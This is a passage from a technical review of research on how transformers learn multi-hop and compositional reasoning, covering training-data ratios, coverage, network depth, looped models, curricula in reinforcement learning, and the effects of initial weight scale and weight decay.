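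In Wang and colleagues' proof, mixing all the lengths works as well as presenting them in order, whereas mixing worked less well in the experiment on the larger set. The proof covers a simplified transformer without feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find the solution in 40,000 steps. The lower bound doesn't apply directly to Yao and colleagues' main experiment, because the profiles already supply the one-hop facts.

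The best evidence that long chains don't require exponentially more data comes from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026). They used looped transformers, which pass the input through the same few layers several times. Their invented world had 200 entities, 10 relations and 2,000 facts. The network trained on 15,000 questions for each chain length and moved on to the next length once it answered 95% of held-out questions correctly. One network needed over 1.3 million training steps to get through the four-hop questions, then learned chains of up to 19 hops in comparatively few more steps. After that, it reached 90% on each of the next three lengths within 8,000 steps. A network that had reached 20 hops and was then trained only on 21-hop questions could reach 90% on them in 50 steps.

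There are 2 million possible four-hop questions in this world, so 15,000 are less than 1% of them. At 19 hops, the share is practically zero. The number of questions per chain length did not have to grow. The main requirement was long initial training, at least 30 times as many steps as Yao and colleagues allowed. This is consistent with a network that takes a long time to learn how to chain facts and then only has to repeat the same operation. The task also makes repetition easier because every step uses the same 2,000 facts, whereas each step in Yao and colleagues' tiers draws on different facts.

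Kohli and colleagues nearly drew a much stronger conclusion from an earlier version of their data. Networks trained on up to 40 hops seemed to solve 80-hop questions, but they were mostly using the last few relations in each question. After many random relations, different starting points tend to lead to the same entity, so the last few relations nearly determine the answer. Kohli and colleagues removed this shortcut by making every relation one-to-one. Yao and colleagues' relations are not one-to-one, but over four hops the shortcut is far too weak to explain 100% accuracy.

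### Too little data or too few layers?

A network can fail on long chains because it was trained on too few questions or because it has too few layers to carry out the steps. Yao and colleagues' 12-layer network had enough layers for four hops, since it succeeded when trained on 2 million questions. They intervened on its internal states and found that it looks up the bridge entities one after another, the first in the shallowest layers and later ones in deeper layers.

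They also proved that, under certain conditions, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the length of the chain. In their questions, the relations come before the person's name, and a transformer can only look back. The last four tokens, starting with the name, therefore have to collect enough information from earlier positions to know where the whole series of relations leads. Suppose the network has L layers with H attention heads each, and its vectors hold d numbers of p bits. If what the heads attend to doesn't depend on the person, the last four tokens can collect at most 4LHdp bits. For some sets of relations, k steps can combine into at least 1.5ᵏ different overall mappings, and telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits. It follows that

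L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The bound is very weak for real networks. With GPT-2 small's 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number, it requires only one layer for every 1.2 million hops. It holds for the worst possible set of relations, and nobody has proved it without the condition on attention. The theorem therefore supports the number of layers growing in proportion to the number of hops for very long chains, but it can't explain why four hops should need more layers than two.

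In a small experiment that gives more direct evidence, Yao and colleagues trained shallower networks on the smaller set, with budgets that were enough for 12-layer networks.

| Layers | Two-hop accuracy | Three-hop accuracy | Four-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Longer chains needed more layers, but whether the requirement rises by one layer per hop depends on the accuracy threshold. As the chains lengthened, the networks needed three, four and five layers to reach 90% accuracy, and three, four and four to reach 80%. Training on more questions or for longer might also have helped the shallow networks.

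Tasks that state the facts in the prompt make it easier to isolate the effect of layers, because the network doesn't have to store any facts. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, used prompts that list pairs of numbers, such as 59 to 67 and 67 to 74, in any order, followed by a starting number. The network has to follow the pairs for a set number of steps. In their analysis, the first layer joins the two numbers of each pair. In later layers, every position can take in what an earlier position has collected if the two have a number in common. Since this happens at many positions at once, the stretch of chain that a position can cover roughly doubles with each layer, and triples if the pairs come in a favourable order. They prove that, under these rules, L attention layers can handle a maximum of between

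2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps,

depending on the order. Two layers can manage one step, three layers three or four, and four layers between seven and 13.

The results from their trained networks are largely consistent with this. A two-layer network scored 100% on one-step problems and 8.4% on two-step problems. Three-layer networks solved three-step problems almost perfectly, but scored 46.1% on four steps and 25.1% on five. The test pairs never occurred in training, so stored answers could not have helped. The data set also grew fivefold with each added step, from 1.2 million sequences for three steps to 6 million for four and 30 million for five. That growth alone doesn't rule out a lack of data, because Yao and colleagues' results suggest that each added step might need ten times as much.

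The order of the pairs gives stronger evidence. According to the analysis, a three-layer network can solve a four-step problem only if the third pair comes after both the second and the fourth in the prompt. Accuracy was about 90% on prompts that met this condition and about 20% on the others. If the order is random, a third of the prompts meet it, so the expected average is 43%, close to the measured 46.1%. A general shortage of training data would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

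Doubling the reach with each layer also requires wide vectors, because each position has to hold several values at once. On three-step problems, a three-layer network scored 11.9% with vectors of 128 numbers and 99.6% with 512. A four-layer network with vectors of 128 came close to 100%, because it could follow the chain one step per layer. So a failure that seems to come from too few layers can also come from vectors that are too narrow.

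When an ordinary transformer stores facts in its weights, it also can't use a fact stored only in an early layer at a later layer, where the second or third step of a chain may need it. Looped transformers avoid this problem because they use the same weights in every pass. With the same 15,000 questions per chain length, Kohli and colleagues' looped networks learned chains of up to 13 hops with six passes and up to 16 with eight. Ordinary four-layer networks stopped at two or three hops, and deeper ones got further. On this task, with the amount of data per length fixed, the number of layers or passes limited how long a chain the networks could learn.

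Extra passes can help even after training. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports tests of these networks with up to ten passes. Networks trained with a varying number of passes solved longer chains with each additional pass, up to 25 hops. Those trained with a fixed number reached 15 hops at seven passes and then stopped improving.

Looping also reduces the data needed for Yao and colleagues' three-hop task. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained six-layer networks on between 2.5% and 25% of the 800,000 questions. Networks that used their layers two or four times learned the task from fewer questions than those that used them once. With 120,000 questions, they also learned faster. In a separate test of how many facts such networks can store, they held about 2 bits per parameter with or without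 looping, so the improvement came from chaining facts more easily rather than storing more of them.

Some networks have enough layers for longer chains but don't use them well. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026), the language model Qwen3-8B correctly answered 41.2% of two- to five-hop questions about fictional facts. Training a small set of additional weights in one of its layers, without adding any layers, raised this to 97.4%. Accuracy on six-hop questions, which the additional training did not include, rose from 23% to 88%.

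## Does the number of examples decide, or what the examples contain?

A larger training set usually also contains more of the possible combinations, more kinds of question and more easy cases. Any of these, rather than size itself, could move a network from memorising to applying rules, in which case the number of examples is only a proxy for them.

A small version of the two-operation task shows how closely these properties are linked. It has 10 starting numbers and 16 ordered pairs of operations, which make 160 possible questions. The table shows what a random sample of these questions contains on average.

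| Questions drawn | Share of the pool | Pairs of operations that occur | Starting numbers per pair that occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 20% | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 40% | 15.9 | 4.0 |

Suppose a network fails when trained on 16 questions and succeeds when trained on 64. The larger set has four times as many examples, but it also contains nearly every pair instead of two-thirds of them, and includes each pair with more starting numbers. The result alone can't show which difference mattered.

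### Questions per fact

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their content on two-hop questions. They generated random worlds in which each entity has 20 relations, each linking it to another random entity. They trained eight-layer transformers on all the single facts and some of the two-hop questions that follow from them. They mainly varied φ, the number of two-hop training questions divided by the number of single facts available for building them.

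A world of 2,000 entities has 40,000 facts. Wang and colleagues used 95% of these to build two-hop training questions and showed the network the other 5% only as single facts. With a ratio φ of 7.2 questions to each fact used in this way, the network trained on about 274,000 questions. It fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, and until then its accuracy on held-out questions never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy came close to 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, a clear case of grokking. Across ratios from 3.6 to 18, networks with a higher ratio generalised sooner. At φ = 18, the network reached 96.7% on held-out questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

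When the number of entities is fixed, a higher ratio φ also means more training questions. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues kept φ at 9.0 and changed the number of entities, so that facts and questions grew in proportion. The gap between fitting the training questions and answering new ones stayed about the same. They conclude that the distribution of the data, not its size, decides when a network groks.

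This comparison is plotted in epochs, so the networks did need more steps in larger worlds. But the time they took to generalise stayed constant relative to the time they took to fit the training data.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the ratio itself matters or the share of possible questions included in training, because the two rise together. Each fact in these worlds can begin about 19 two-hop questions, so a ratio of 9 always means that training includes about 47% of the possible questions, and a ratio of 18 means about 95%. Worlds with 40 relations per entity would separate the two, because a ratio of 9 would then cover only about 24% of the possible questions.

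The result is strong evidence against a universal number of examples at which networks start to generalise. It conflicts less with the critical data sizes from modular arithmetic, since those experiments mostly varied the number of examples within one table, where that number determines the share of the table covered. The two kinds of task also grow differently, because a single rule covers an addition table of any size, while every new entity adds 20 arbitrary facts that even a rule-based solution has to store.

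Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio by counting stored facts. With A single facts, a memorising solution stores those facts and the φA answers to the training questions. A rule-based solution stores one copy of the facts in the lower layers, for the first hop, and a second copy in the upper layers, for the second hop. The comparison is

(A + φA) / 2A = (1 + φ) / 2.

Memorising takes about four times as much storage as applying the rule at φ = 7.2 and 9.5 times as much at φ = 18. The ratio does not depend on A, which fits the finding that the size of the world made no difference.

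This count explains faster generalisation better than it explains a threshold. The upper layers need only the facts that occur as second hops, and each training question adds at most one of those. So even at a very low ratio, applying the rule never requires storing more facts than memorising does. If there is a minimum ratio, it must have another cause, such as the capacity needed for the mechanism that chains facts, or the difficulty of finding that mechanism during training.

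### Facts in the right position

The ratio φ is also the average number of training questions in which a fact serves as the second hop. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) showed why this position matters by removing particular kinds of training example in experiments on similar artificial worlds.

First they removed all the single facts and trained only on two-hop questions. The network still learned to answer new two-hop questions, though much later than when it also trained on the single facts.

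Then they chose some facts and removed every training question that used them as the second hop. The network consistently failed on test questions that needed those facts as the second hop, but its accuracy on other questions did not change. It failed even when the training data included the same facts as first hops or on their own. The network could use facts in new questions earlier if they occurred more often as second hops.

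These results suggest that the ratio matters because it affects how many facts occur as a second hop in training. In a random world like Wang and colleagues', the share of facts that never do is about e^(−φ), where φ is the ratio. This share is 61% at a ratio of 0.5, 2.7% at 3.6 and 0.07% at 7.2. At a ratio of 0.5, a network that needs to see each fact as a second hop could answer only about 39% of new questions by chaining, however large the world was.

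At a ratio of 7.2, nearly every fact already appears at least once as a second hop, but generalisation still came sooner at higher ratios. A single appearance therefore can't be the whole explanation. Seeing the fact repeatedly with different first hops probably helps as well.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) gives a more general explanation, based on which parts of an input a network can treat as interchangeable. Suppose "Jennifer's instructor" and "Mark's uncle" are both Robert. If the two phrases lead to the same answers in several training questions, a network can learn to treat them alike. If it has also seen who the doctor of Mark's uncle is, it can then name the doctor of Jennifer's instructor. If no training question asks for Robert's doctor as a second hop, the network has no answer to carry over. This also shows how a network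 could learn from two-hop questions without seeing the single facts.

The paper defines a data set's coverage as the set of inputs that such exchanges can reach. An experimenter can compute coverage before training, and it can exclude questions that a random split would count as in-distribution. Two training sets of equal size can therefore support answers to very different numbers of new questions.

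Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit with facts written in natural language. Their model recalled 97% of the single facts but failed to combine them. They tried nine ways of adding examples that combine facts, which helped with new questions about the individuals in those examples but never with questions about other individuals. More examples of the same kind about the same individuals would presumably not have helped with the others.

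Seeing every fact many times isn't enough on longer chains. When Yao and colleagues' network failed after training on 1 million four-hop questions, each final fact had appeared in the final position about 500 times. The ratio of questions to relevant facts was 125, far above the highest ratio that Wang and colleagues tried. For three-hop questions, the largest training set that failed had a ratio of about 17. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) accordingly lists the scale of the data as an influence separate from the ratio. At least within a fixed number of training steps, a ratio that is ample for two hops may be far too low for four.

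### Why comparison succeeded where composition failed

Wang and colleagues tested their networks on questions built entirely from the 5% of facts that training had shown only on their own. This test, which they call out-of-distribution, differs from one with unseen pairs of operations because the individual facts were never combined in training. On two-hop composition, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million training steps. Neither raising the ratio nor enlarging the world helped.

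Ye and colleagues narrowed down the problem by mixing the two groups of facts. Their network eventually answered questions whose first hop was a fact it had seen only on its own, as long as it had seen the other fact used as a second hop in training. It never learned to answer questions whose second hop was a fact it had seen only on its own, even when it had seen the other fact used as a first hop.

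Wang and colleagues' networks did succeed at comparing two entities. This world had 1,000 entities with 20 attributes, such as age, and 20 possible values for each attribute. Each question gave an attribute and two entities, and the network had to answer whether the first entity's value was lower than, equal to or higher than the second's. With φ = 7.2, networks learned to compare entities correctly even when the relevant facts had never appeared in a training comparison. Higher ratios again made them learn sooner.

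Composition and comparison both combine two facts, but composition needs a second copy of the facts in the later layers. If a fact never occurs as a second hop in training, nothing leads the network to store a copy of it there. For comparison, the network can look up both facts at the same time in the same layers, where it already stores every fact.

If this explanation is right, letting the later layers use the facts stored in the earlier ones should remove the failure. Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, and the network began to answer the composition questions on which accuracy had stayed at zero, although it learned them much more slowly than the in-distribution ones. What a training set has to contain therefore depends on the architecture and the task. Karmim and colleagues suggest that a model must see facts in combination to learn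 this kind of reasoning, but that is too general given the results for the comparison task and the network with shared weights.

### Raising the ratio in real data

Real collections of facts often have too few connections to support many two-hop questions. 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, has only about one such question for every two single facts. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) used a language model to generate more facts and questions, then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on the enlarged set. Their thresholds of about 3.6 two-hop questions per single fact for slow generalisation and up to 18 for fast generalisation came from earlier work, not their own measurements.

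| Task | Facts and questions before | Facts and questions after | Ratio after | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on facts never combined in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 120 and 60 | 1,000 and 8,000 | 8 | 100% | 96% |
| Composition | 200 and 100 | 800 and 5,000 | 6.25 | 93% | 7% |

Without the additions, the last column was 59% for comparison and 3% for composition. The comparison questions asked whether two places are in the same country, with balanced answers, so 59% is not far above guessing. Wang and colleagues' artificial worlds showed the same contrast between the two tasks, so it is less likely to be an accident of random facts. The figures come from the best of three runs, though Abramov and colleagues report that runs varied by only one or two points.

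The experiment can't show that the higher ratio caused the improvement, because the comparison training set also became 50 times as large and the composition set 19 times. A control with the same total of 9,000 examples but the original ratio would have 6,000 facts and 3,000 questions. If a network trained on that set failed to generalise, the evidence that the ratio caused the improvement would be much stronger.

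Abramov and colleagues give a good reason why just writing more questions may not work. They show that in a large random network of facts, the two-hop ratio can't exceed roughly the average number of facts per entity. With two facts per entity, the ratio stops at about 2, and raising it to 3.6 requires new facts that connect the existing entities. Some of the facts they generated were false but could still help, because the model was learning how to connect facts and did not need them to be true. For a model that people consult about medicine, that benefit would not justify training on false facts.

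*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) raises the ratio without inventing facts, by keeping only a densely connected part of Wikidata5M, a large collection of real facts. The paper puts Wang and colleagues' threshold at about 5.4, whereas Abramov and colleagues give 3.6 as the minimum. Neither figure should be treated as a measured boundary, because Wang and colleagues reported that generalisation gets gradually faster as the ratio rises.

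### How much of a chain each example shows

Training examples can also differ in how much of a long chain they contain. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, built chains of letters in which each letter's value is calculated from the previous letter's value, for example by adding 1. Training sequences contained only short fragments of a chain, mixed with irrelevant letters that had random values. In the test, the network had to write out the whole chain with every value correct.

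Accuracy was low when the fragments were shorter than about 0.3 times the length of the test chain, and rose sharply to nearly 100% at that ratio. Larger networks showed the same pattern. But Yin and Wang's main experiments used chains of 5, 10 and 15 letters and fragments of 2, 3, 4 and 6. Only four of these combinations fall below 0.3, and three of them involve the longest chain. The threshold could therefore partly reflect the length of the test chain, and might be different for other lengths.

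The networks also needed worked examples in the prompt. Without them, they computed the right value for a letter when given the correct steps before it, but almost never produced the letters in the right order. One or more examples, each showing the complete chain with different numbers, largely solved this. So the networks had learned the individual steps from fragments and could apply them in a longer sequence, but they copied the order from the prompt. The figure of 0.3 is how similar training has to be for this to work, and it doesn't apply to k-hop questions, where the network gets no example and can't write down intermediate answers.

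### Easy cases in reinforcement learning

The mix of easy and hard cases matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task with two separate chains and a starting point on one of them. The model writes out steps until it reaches the end of a chain, and it gets a reward only if that chain contains the starting point.

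A simplified one-layer transformer provably learns to follow the chain efficiently if a constant share of training problems start close to the end. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes from its initial state unless training time is exponential in the chain's length.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model takes each step correctly with probability p and, after any mistake, is equally likely to finish on either chain. It then earns the reward on a problem of k steps with probability ½ + ½pᵏ. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.55 increases this probability by about 0.026 on two-step problems but by only 0.00005 on 15-step problems. A model trained only on long problems therefore gets almost no extra reward for improving at single steps, and adding more long problems doesn't change that.

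Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained two language models on systems of arithmetic equations, graded by how much reasoning they require. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and the other had already been trained on worked solutions to simpler problems of this type.

| Model | Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 15 only | 52.9% |
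| General-purpose | 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| General-purpose | 1 to 10 | 91.6% |
| Trained on simpler problems | 20 only | 43.15% |
| Trained on simpler problems | 1 to 20 | 84.77% |
| Trained on simpler problems | 1 to 17 | 78.68% |

Both models did much better on the hardest problems after training on a mixture of difficulty levels, even when the mixture left out the hardest level. Because a mixture is more varied, Ran-Milo and colleagues ran another comparison that fixed the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget. Including easy problems still raised accuracy substantially. This is unusually good evidence that content matters, because neither variety nor the amount of training can explain the gain. But very easy problems alone were not enough.

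The result may not apply to networks trained on correct answers. On Yao and colleagues' larger data set, mixing short questions with long ones from the start did not reduce the number of four-hop questions needed. A network trained on correct answers gets information from every hard example, while one trained on rewards has to solve some of them first.

### New names for the same rule

Variety can also mean the number of different symbols to which a rule applies. In *When Can Transformers Reason with Abstract Symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on short programs such as "a=1;b=-1;print(a)", which should output 1. The test used the same two program patterns with variable names that never occurred in training. A network could succeed by comparing the printed name with the assigned ones, but not by associating answers with particular names.

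With more training examples, the transformers got better at programs with new names. But Boix-Adserà and colleagues chose the names for n examples from an alphabet of n names, so a training set of 1,000 programs had ten times as many names to choose from as a set of 100. The improvement could therefore have come from more programs, more varied names, or both.

Their theory does separate them. For a very wide one-layer transformer in which only the final layer is trained, they prove that with high probability the error on new names is at most

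C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

where n is the number of examples, ρ measures the variety of names, δ is a small allowed probability of failure and C is a constant for the task. The first term comes from possible noise in the training answers and shrinks with more examples. The second shrinks only with more variety. If each program uses two names from an alphabet of m equally common ones, ρ is m/2. With ten names, the second term is 0.45C however many examples there are, and with 1,000 names it is 0.045C.

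This is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that a network trained on ten names must fail. Still, ten names allow only 180 distinct programs of this kind. Once the training set contains all of them, any further examples will be repeats unless the experimenter adds names.

The amount of data needed also depended on the architecture. Adding one trainable parameter to each attention head, which makes it easier to detect that two symbols are the same, reduced the data needed about tenfold on several of these tasks. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove that multilayer perceptrons trained by the usual methods can't learn to handle new names from any amount of data.

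### Changing the content at a fixed size

The most direct evidence that content matters comes from experiments that keep the number of examples constant. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, researchers trained every network on 100,000 examples of string functions applied one after another, such as sorting letters and extracting vowels. They changed only which sequences of functions went into training and which into the test.

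Sometimes two different sequences compute the same function. For example, "a then b" and "b then a" both add 6 on the two-operation task. If one is in training and the other in the test, a network can pass without combining anything. When the researchers removed all such overlap, accuracy on new sequences fell to almost zero for networks that gave only the final answer. The researchers also varied how often each function occurred in a given position or next to a given neighbour. The more these frequencies differed between training and test, the worse the networks did, including those that wrote out intermediate results. The networks all fitted their training examples perfectly, so neither the size of the training set nor training accuracy predicted how they would do.

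Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) make a related argument about language in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They note that variety usually grows with the size of a data set, but that an experimenter can also increase it separately. They measure variety by the number of grammatical rules that build a given type of phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one kind of noun phrase, and "a cat on a mat" as another, so adding new nouns does not increase variety by this measure.

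A known difficulty in the COGS task is that phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. Adding other ways of building noun phrases to the training sentences helped networks handle the unfamiliar structure. More varied structures in the training data also improved generalisation in over a hundred variants of SCAN, a task that turns written commands into series of actions. Transformers may have struggled with new sentence structures in previous work because they had too few kinds of structure to learn from, and not because of an inherent weakness, as that work had suggested.

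The same approach could separate the effect of training-set size from that of variety on the two-operation task. Suppose an experimenter uses eight operations, which give 64 ordered pairs, and holds back the same 16 pairs from every network. The training sets could be as follows.

| Pairs in training | Starting numbers per pair | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 480 |
| 24 | 20 | 480 |
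| 48 | 10 | 480 |
| 48 | 20 | 960 |
| 48 | 30 | 1,440 |

The first three training sets have the same number of examples but increasing numbers of pairs, and the last three have the same pairs but increasing numbers of examples. Every set should include each operation followed by itself, so that the effect of each single operation can be worked out from the data. Each operation should occur equally often in first and second place. Both orders of a pair should be either trained on or held back together, and no held-back pair should have the same total effect as a trained one, or a network could pass the test by recognising a total effect it saw in training.

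If accuracy on the held-back pairs rose across the first three sets and stayed level across the last three, variety would explain why larger training sets help on this task. The opposite result would suggest that the number of examples explains it. At a fixed set size, more pairs mean fewer starting numbers for each, so a decline across the first three sets could also mean that ten numbers are too few to learn what a pair does. Each network should train from several random starts, first for the same number of steps and then until its accuracy stops changing.

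### What size does by itself

The effect of dataset size is easiest to isolate with random labels, because there is no rule to discover and there are no useful combinations for the examples to cover. Song and Ye, and Varma and colleagues, found that even with random labels, memorising takes longer and needs larger weights as the number of examples grows.

This gives the rule an advantage only if the examples provide enough information to learn it and the amount the rule must store doesn't grow at the same rate. In Wang and colleagues' larger worlds, both solutions had more facts to store, and the relative delay stayed the same. In an addition table of fixed size, only the memorising solution must store more as the training set grows, so the number of examples can matter much more. Extra examples can also average out errors in the training answers, as the first term in Boix-Adserà and colleagues'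 formula describes, but most of the synthetic tasks here have no such errors.

On PrOntoQA, a larger training set has more answers to memorise, but also more hierarchies of categories and more arrangements of the facts. The slow-then-fast curve doesn't separate the effects of these changes. To show that the number of questions alone explains the curve, an experimenter would have to add questions about a fixed set of hierarchies and find the same change from slow to fast.

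## How do starting weights and weight decay change the outcome?

Many different sets of weights can fit the same training examples perfectly, and the starting weights and weight decay can affect which set training reaches. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the same 900,000 sequences of the two-operation task, changing only the size of the starting weights and the strength of weight decay. Some networks memorised answers, some memorised pairs of operations, and some learned the individual operations.

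### Three phases

Zhang and colleagues trained ten-layer versions of GPT-2 on 14 pairs, all except "c then d" and "d then c". They first kept the weight decay coefficient at 0.01 and varied γ, the exponent in the standard deviation d^(−γ) of the starting weights. As the starting weights got smaller, the results went through three phases. The table gives an example value of γ for each phase and the standard deviation it produces in a layer with 400 inputs.

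| Phase | Example γ | Standard deviation | New examples of trained pairs | Pairs absent from training | Likely solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | Poor | Poor | Stored answers |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Good | Poor | Pair-level memorisation |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.008 | Good | Good | Single operations |

In phase 2, networks with larger starting weights often gave different answers to "c then d" and "d then c", as if each ordered pair were a separate operation, while those with smaller starting weights mostly gave the same answer to both. So as the starting weights shrink, networks go from storing answers to learning one mapping per ordered pair, then one per unordered pair, and finally one per single operation, needing fewer mappings each time.

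Stronger weight decay moved networks in the same direction as smaller starting weights. A coefficient of 0.01 is weak in these experiments: at a learning rate of 0.00025, the default peak in the 2024 experiments, it would shrink a weight that the training examples don't affect by only about a fifth over all 92,000 steps. Large random weights therefore mostly remain unless training on the examples changes them, which helps explain why the starting scale matters so much.

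The boundaries between the phases depend on accuracy cut-offs. Zhang and colleagues count in-distribution accuracy below 90% as poor, and in one analysis they place a network in phase 3 once its accuracy on unseen pairs passes 50%. Each result is an average of three runs, so 67% could mean that two networks learned the rule perfectly and the third did not learn it at all.

### A false answer and its mirror image

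In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on a false answer for "c then d" and left "d then c" out of training. A network that subtracted 6 for "d then c" was copying the mirrored pair, while one that subtracted 10 was composing the two operations.

Both answers fit the training data, so neither is correct in the usual sense. The experiment therefore measures which of the two ways the network tends to generalise. The design also makes composing harder, because a network that has learned c and d separately must store "c then d" as an exception.

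Zhang and colleagues ran the test on transformers with two to six layers and a single attention head. With fairly large starting weights, the networks subtracted 6 in nearly 100% of cases. With small starting weights, they tended to subtract 10, despite the contrary example. Deep networks with very large starting weights did badly even on the pairs in their training set. In four runs for each setting, GPT-2 showed a similar shift from copying to composing, over a narrower range of γ.

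These results are better evidence of what networks can do with a favourable learning rate than of what they usually do. For each random start, Zhang and colleagues tried nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for subtracting 6 and, separately, the highest for subtracting 10, then averaged each over three starts. A setting that led to copying at one learning rate and composing at another would therefore score well on both measures.

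In a further experiment, three-layer networks with γ = 0.5 composed more often at higher learning rates (tested from 0.00005 to 0.0006) and at higher weight decay (tested from 0.003 to 0.3). Zhang and colleagues left both "c then d" and "d then c" out of the training data for this experiment, because the false answer made training unstable when the learning rate was high and the starting weights were small.

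### Why small weights might lead to the rule

Zhang and colleagues propose that a network with small starting weights can't fit anything until those weights grow, and that learning four single operations requires the least growth. With larger starting weights, the network already turns each input into a rich random mixture of features, so small adjustments are enough to attach an answer to each of the ten unordered pairs or, when the starting weights are very large, to every individual example.

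Single operations could have an advantage because each appears in several training pairs. Of the 14 pairs, a and b each occur in seven, and c and d each occur in five. Half of the pairs therefore push the network towards learning what a does, but only one pushes it towards a separate mapping for "a then b".

Small starting weights can magnify this advantage, because each layer's adjustments depend on the size of the weights in the other layers, so a mechanism that is already larger tends to grow faster. Suppose two mechanisms start at size w and grow exponentially, and the one that many pairs share grows five times as fast. When the shared mechanism reaches size 1, the other has reached w^0.8. For w = 0.3 that is 0.38, so both contribute to the answer. For w = 0.008 it is only 0.02, so the shared mechanism can fit the data before the other has much effect. The factor of five is made up, and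 real transformers are far more complicated, but the example shows how the scale of the starting weights alone could change the outcome.

In their theory of small initialisation, Yao and colleagues also trace the preference to early training, particularly to the attention blocks and the token embeddings.

### Exceptions slow down a network that learns rules

Zhang and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that pairs with wrong answers would slow down networks with small starting weights but not those with large ones, and their 2025 test confirmed this.

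Zhang and colleagues also measured how quickly networks with small starting weights learned each of the 16 pairs. They gave "a then b" and "b then a" the same wrong answer and recorded how many epochs each pair took to reach 60% accuracy on its training examples. The two altered pairs were slow, as expected, but so were "a then a" and "b then b", whose answers were correct. This suggests that the networks were learning single operations, because the altered pairs would then give them conflicting evidence about what a and b do. If the networks stored each pair separately, "a then a" and "b then b" should be no harder to learn than "c then c".

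Zhang and colleagues suggest using this effect to find mislabelled data, since examples that break the rule should take longer to learn. But correct exceptions would also be slow to learn, as would correct examples that depend on the same operations, so slow learning alone doesn't identify an error.

The slowdown also suggests a drawback of small starting weights and strong decay. Zhang and colleagues warn that favouring the rule may weaken a network's ability to memorise. This hardly matters on the two-operation task, but it could on k-hop questions, because the network must memorise thousands of arbitrary facts before it can chain them.

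### SCAN, COGS and addition

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on language-like tasks at several training set sizes, again comparing small starting weights and strong weight decay against large starting weights and weak decay.

SCAN is a task of turning commands into actions. In the version tested, the command "turn left" appears only by itself in training, while other commands also appear in combinations. The test uses combinations that include "turn left". The configuration with small starting weights and strong weight decay did better at every training set size.

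On COGS, a task of representing sentence meanings, the configuration with small starting weights and strong weight decay again did better at all sizes on both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. The in-distribution test puts different words into familiar structures. The out-of-distribution test draws equally on 21 kinds of unfamiliar combination.

On COGS, both configurations exceeded 99% in-distribution accuracy with 20,000 examples, but an out-of-distribution gap remained between them. Anyone studying training set size who measured only in-distribution accuracy would conclude that 20,000 examples were enough and that the configuration no longer made a difference. The comparison can't show whether the starting weights or the weight decay caused the gap, because the two changed together, as they did on PrOntoQA.

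A different test trained networks on ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 999, but left out every sum in which both numbers lay between 400 and 600. This removed a block of about 40,000 neighbouring questions, so a network couldn't answer most of them by adapting a nearly identical training example. Small starting weights or strong decay generally gave both a two-layer network and GPT-2 good accuracy in the missing block, while large starting weights or weak decay left errors.

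The effect also appears in models other than transformers. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained an image generator on four of the eight combinations of two colours, two shapes and two sizes. With the usual starting weights, it drew triangles for two unseen combinations that should have had circles, but with smaller starting weights it drew circles.

### When weight decay acts

Ali asked whether weight decay has to act throughout training. The two-layer networks used vectors of 64 numbers and were trained on Ali's version of the two-operation task, which has eight random reshufflings of 16 symbols. The training set combined all 16 symbols with 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of reshufflings, giving 720 examples, and the test set used the other 19 pairs. Random guessing would score about 6%.

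Without weight decay, networks scored between 13% and 17% on unseen pairs at every starting scale that Ali tried, so small starting weights were not enough for networks to generalise on this task. With a constant weight decay coefficient of 0.001 over 20,000 steps, the average was 91%. Applying decay only from step 5,000 to step 10,000 gave 93%, but Ali used a coefficient four times as large, so the coefficient multiplied by the number of steps was 20 in both cases.

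With that total fixed, the timing made a large difference. The table gives average accuracy on unseen pairs over three random starts.

| When decay acted | For 2,000 steps, coefficient 0.01 | For 5,000 steps, coefficient 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10% | 15% |
| In the middle | 85% | 91% |
| Late in training | 50% | 74% |

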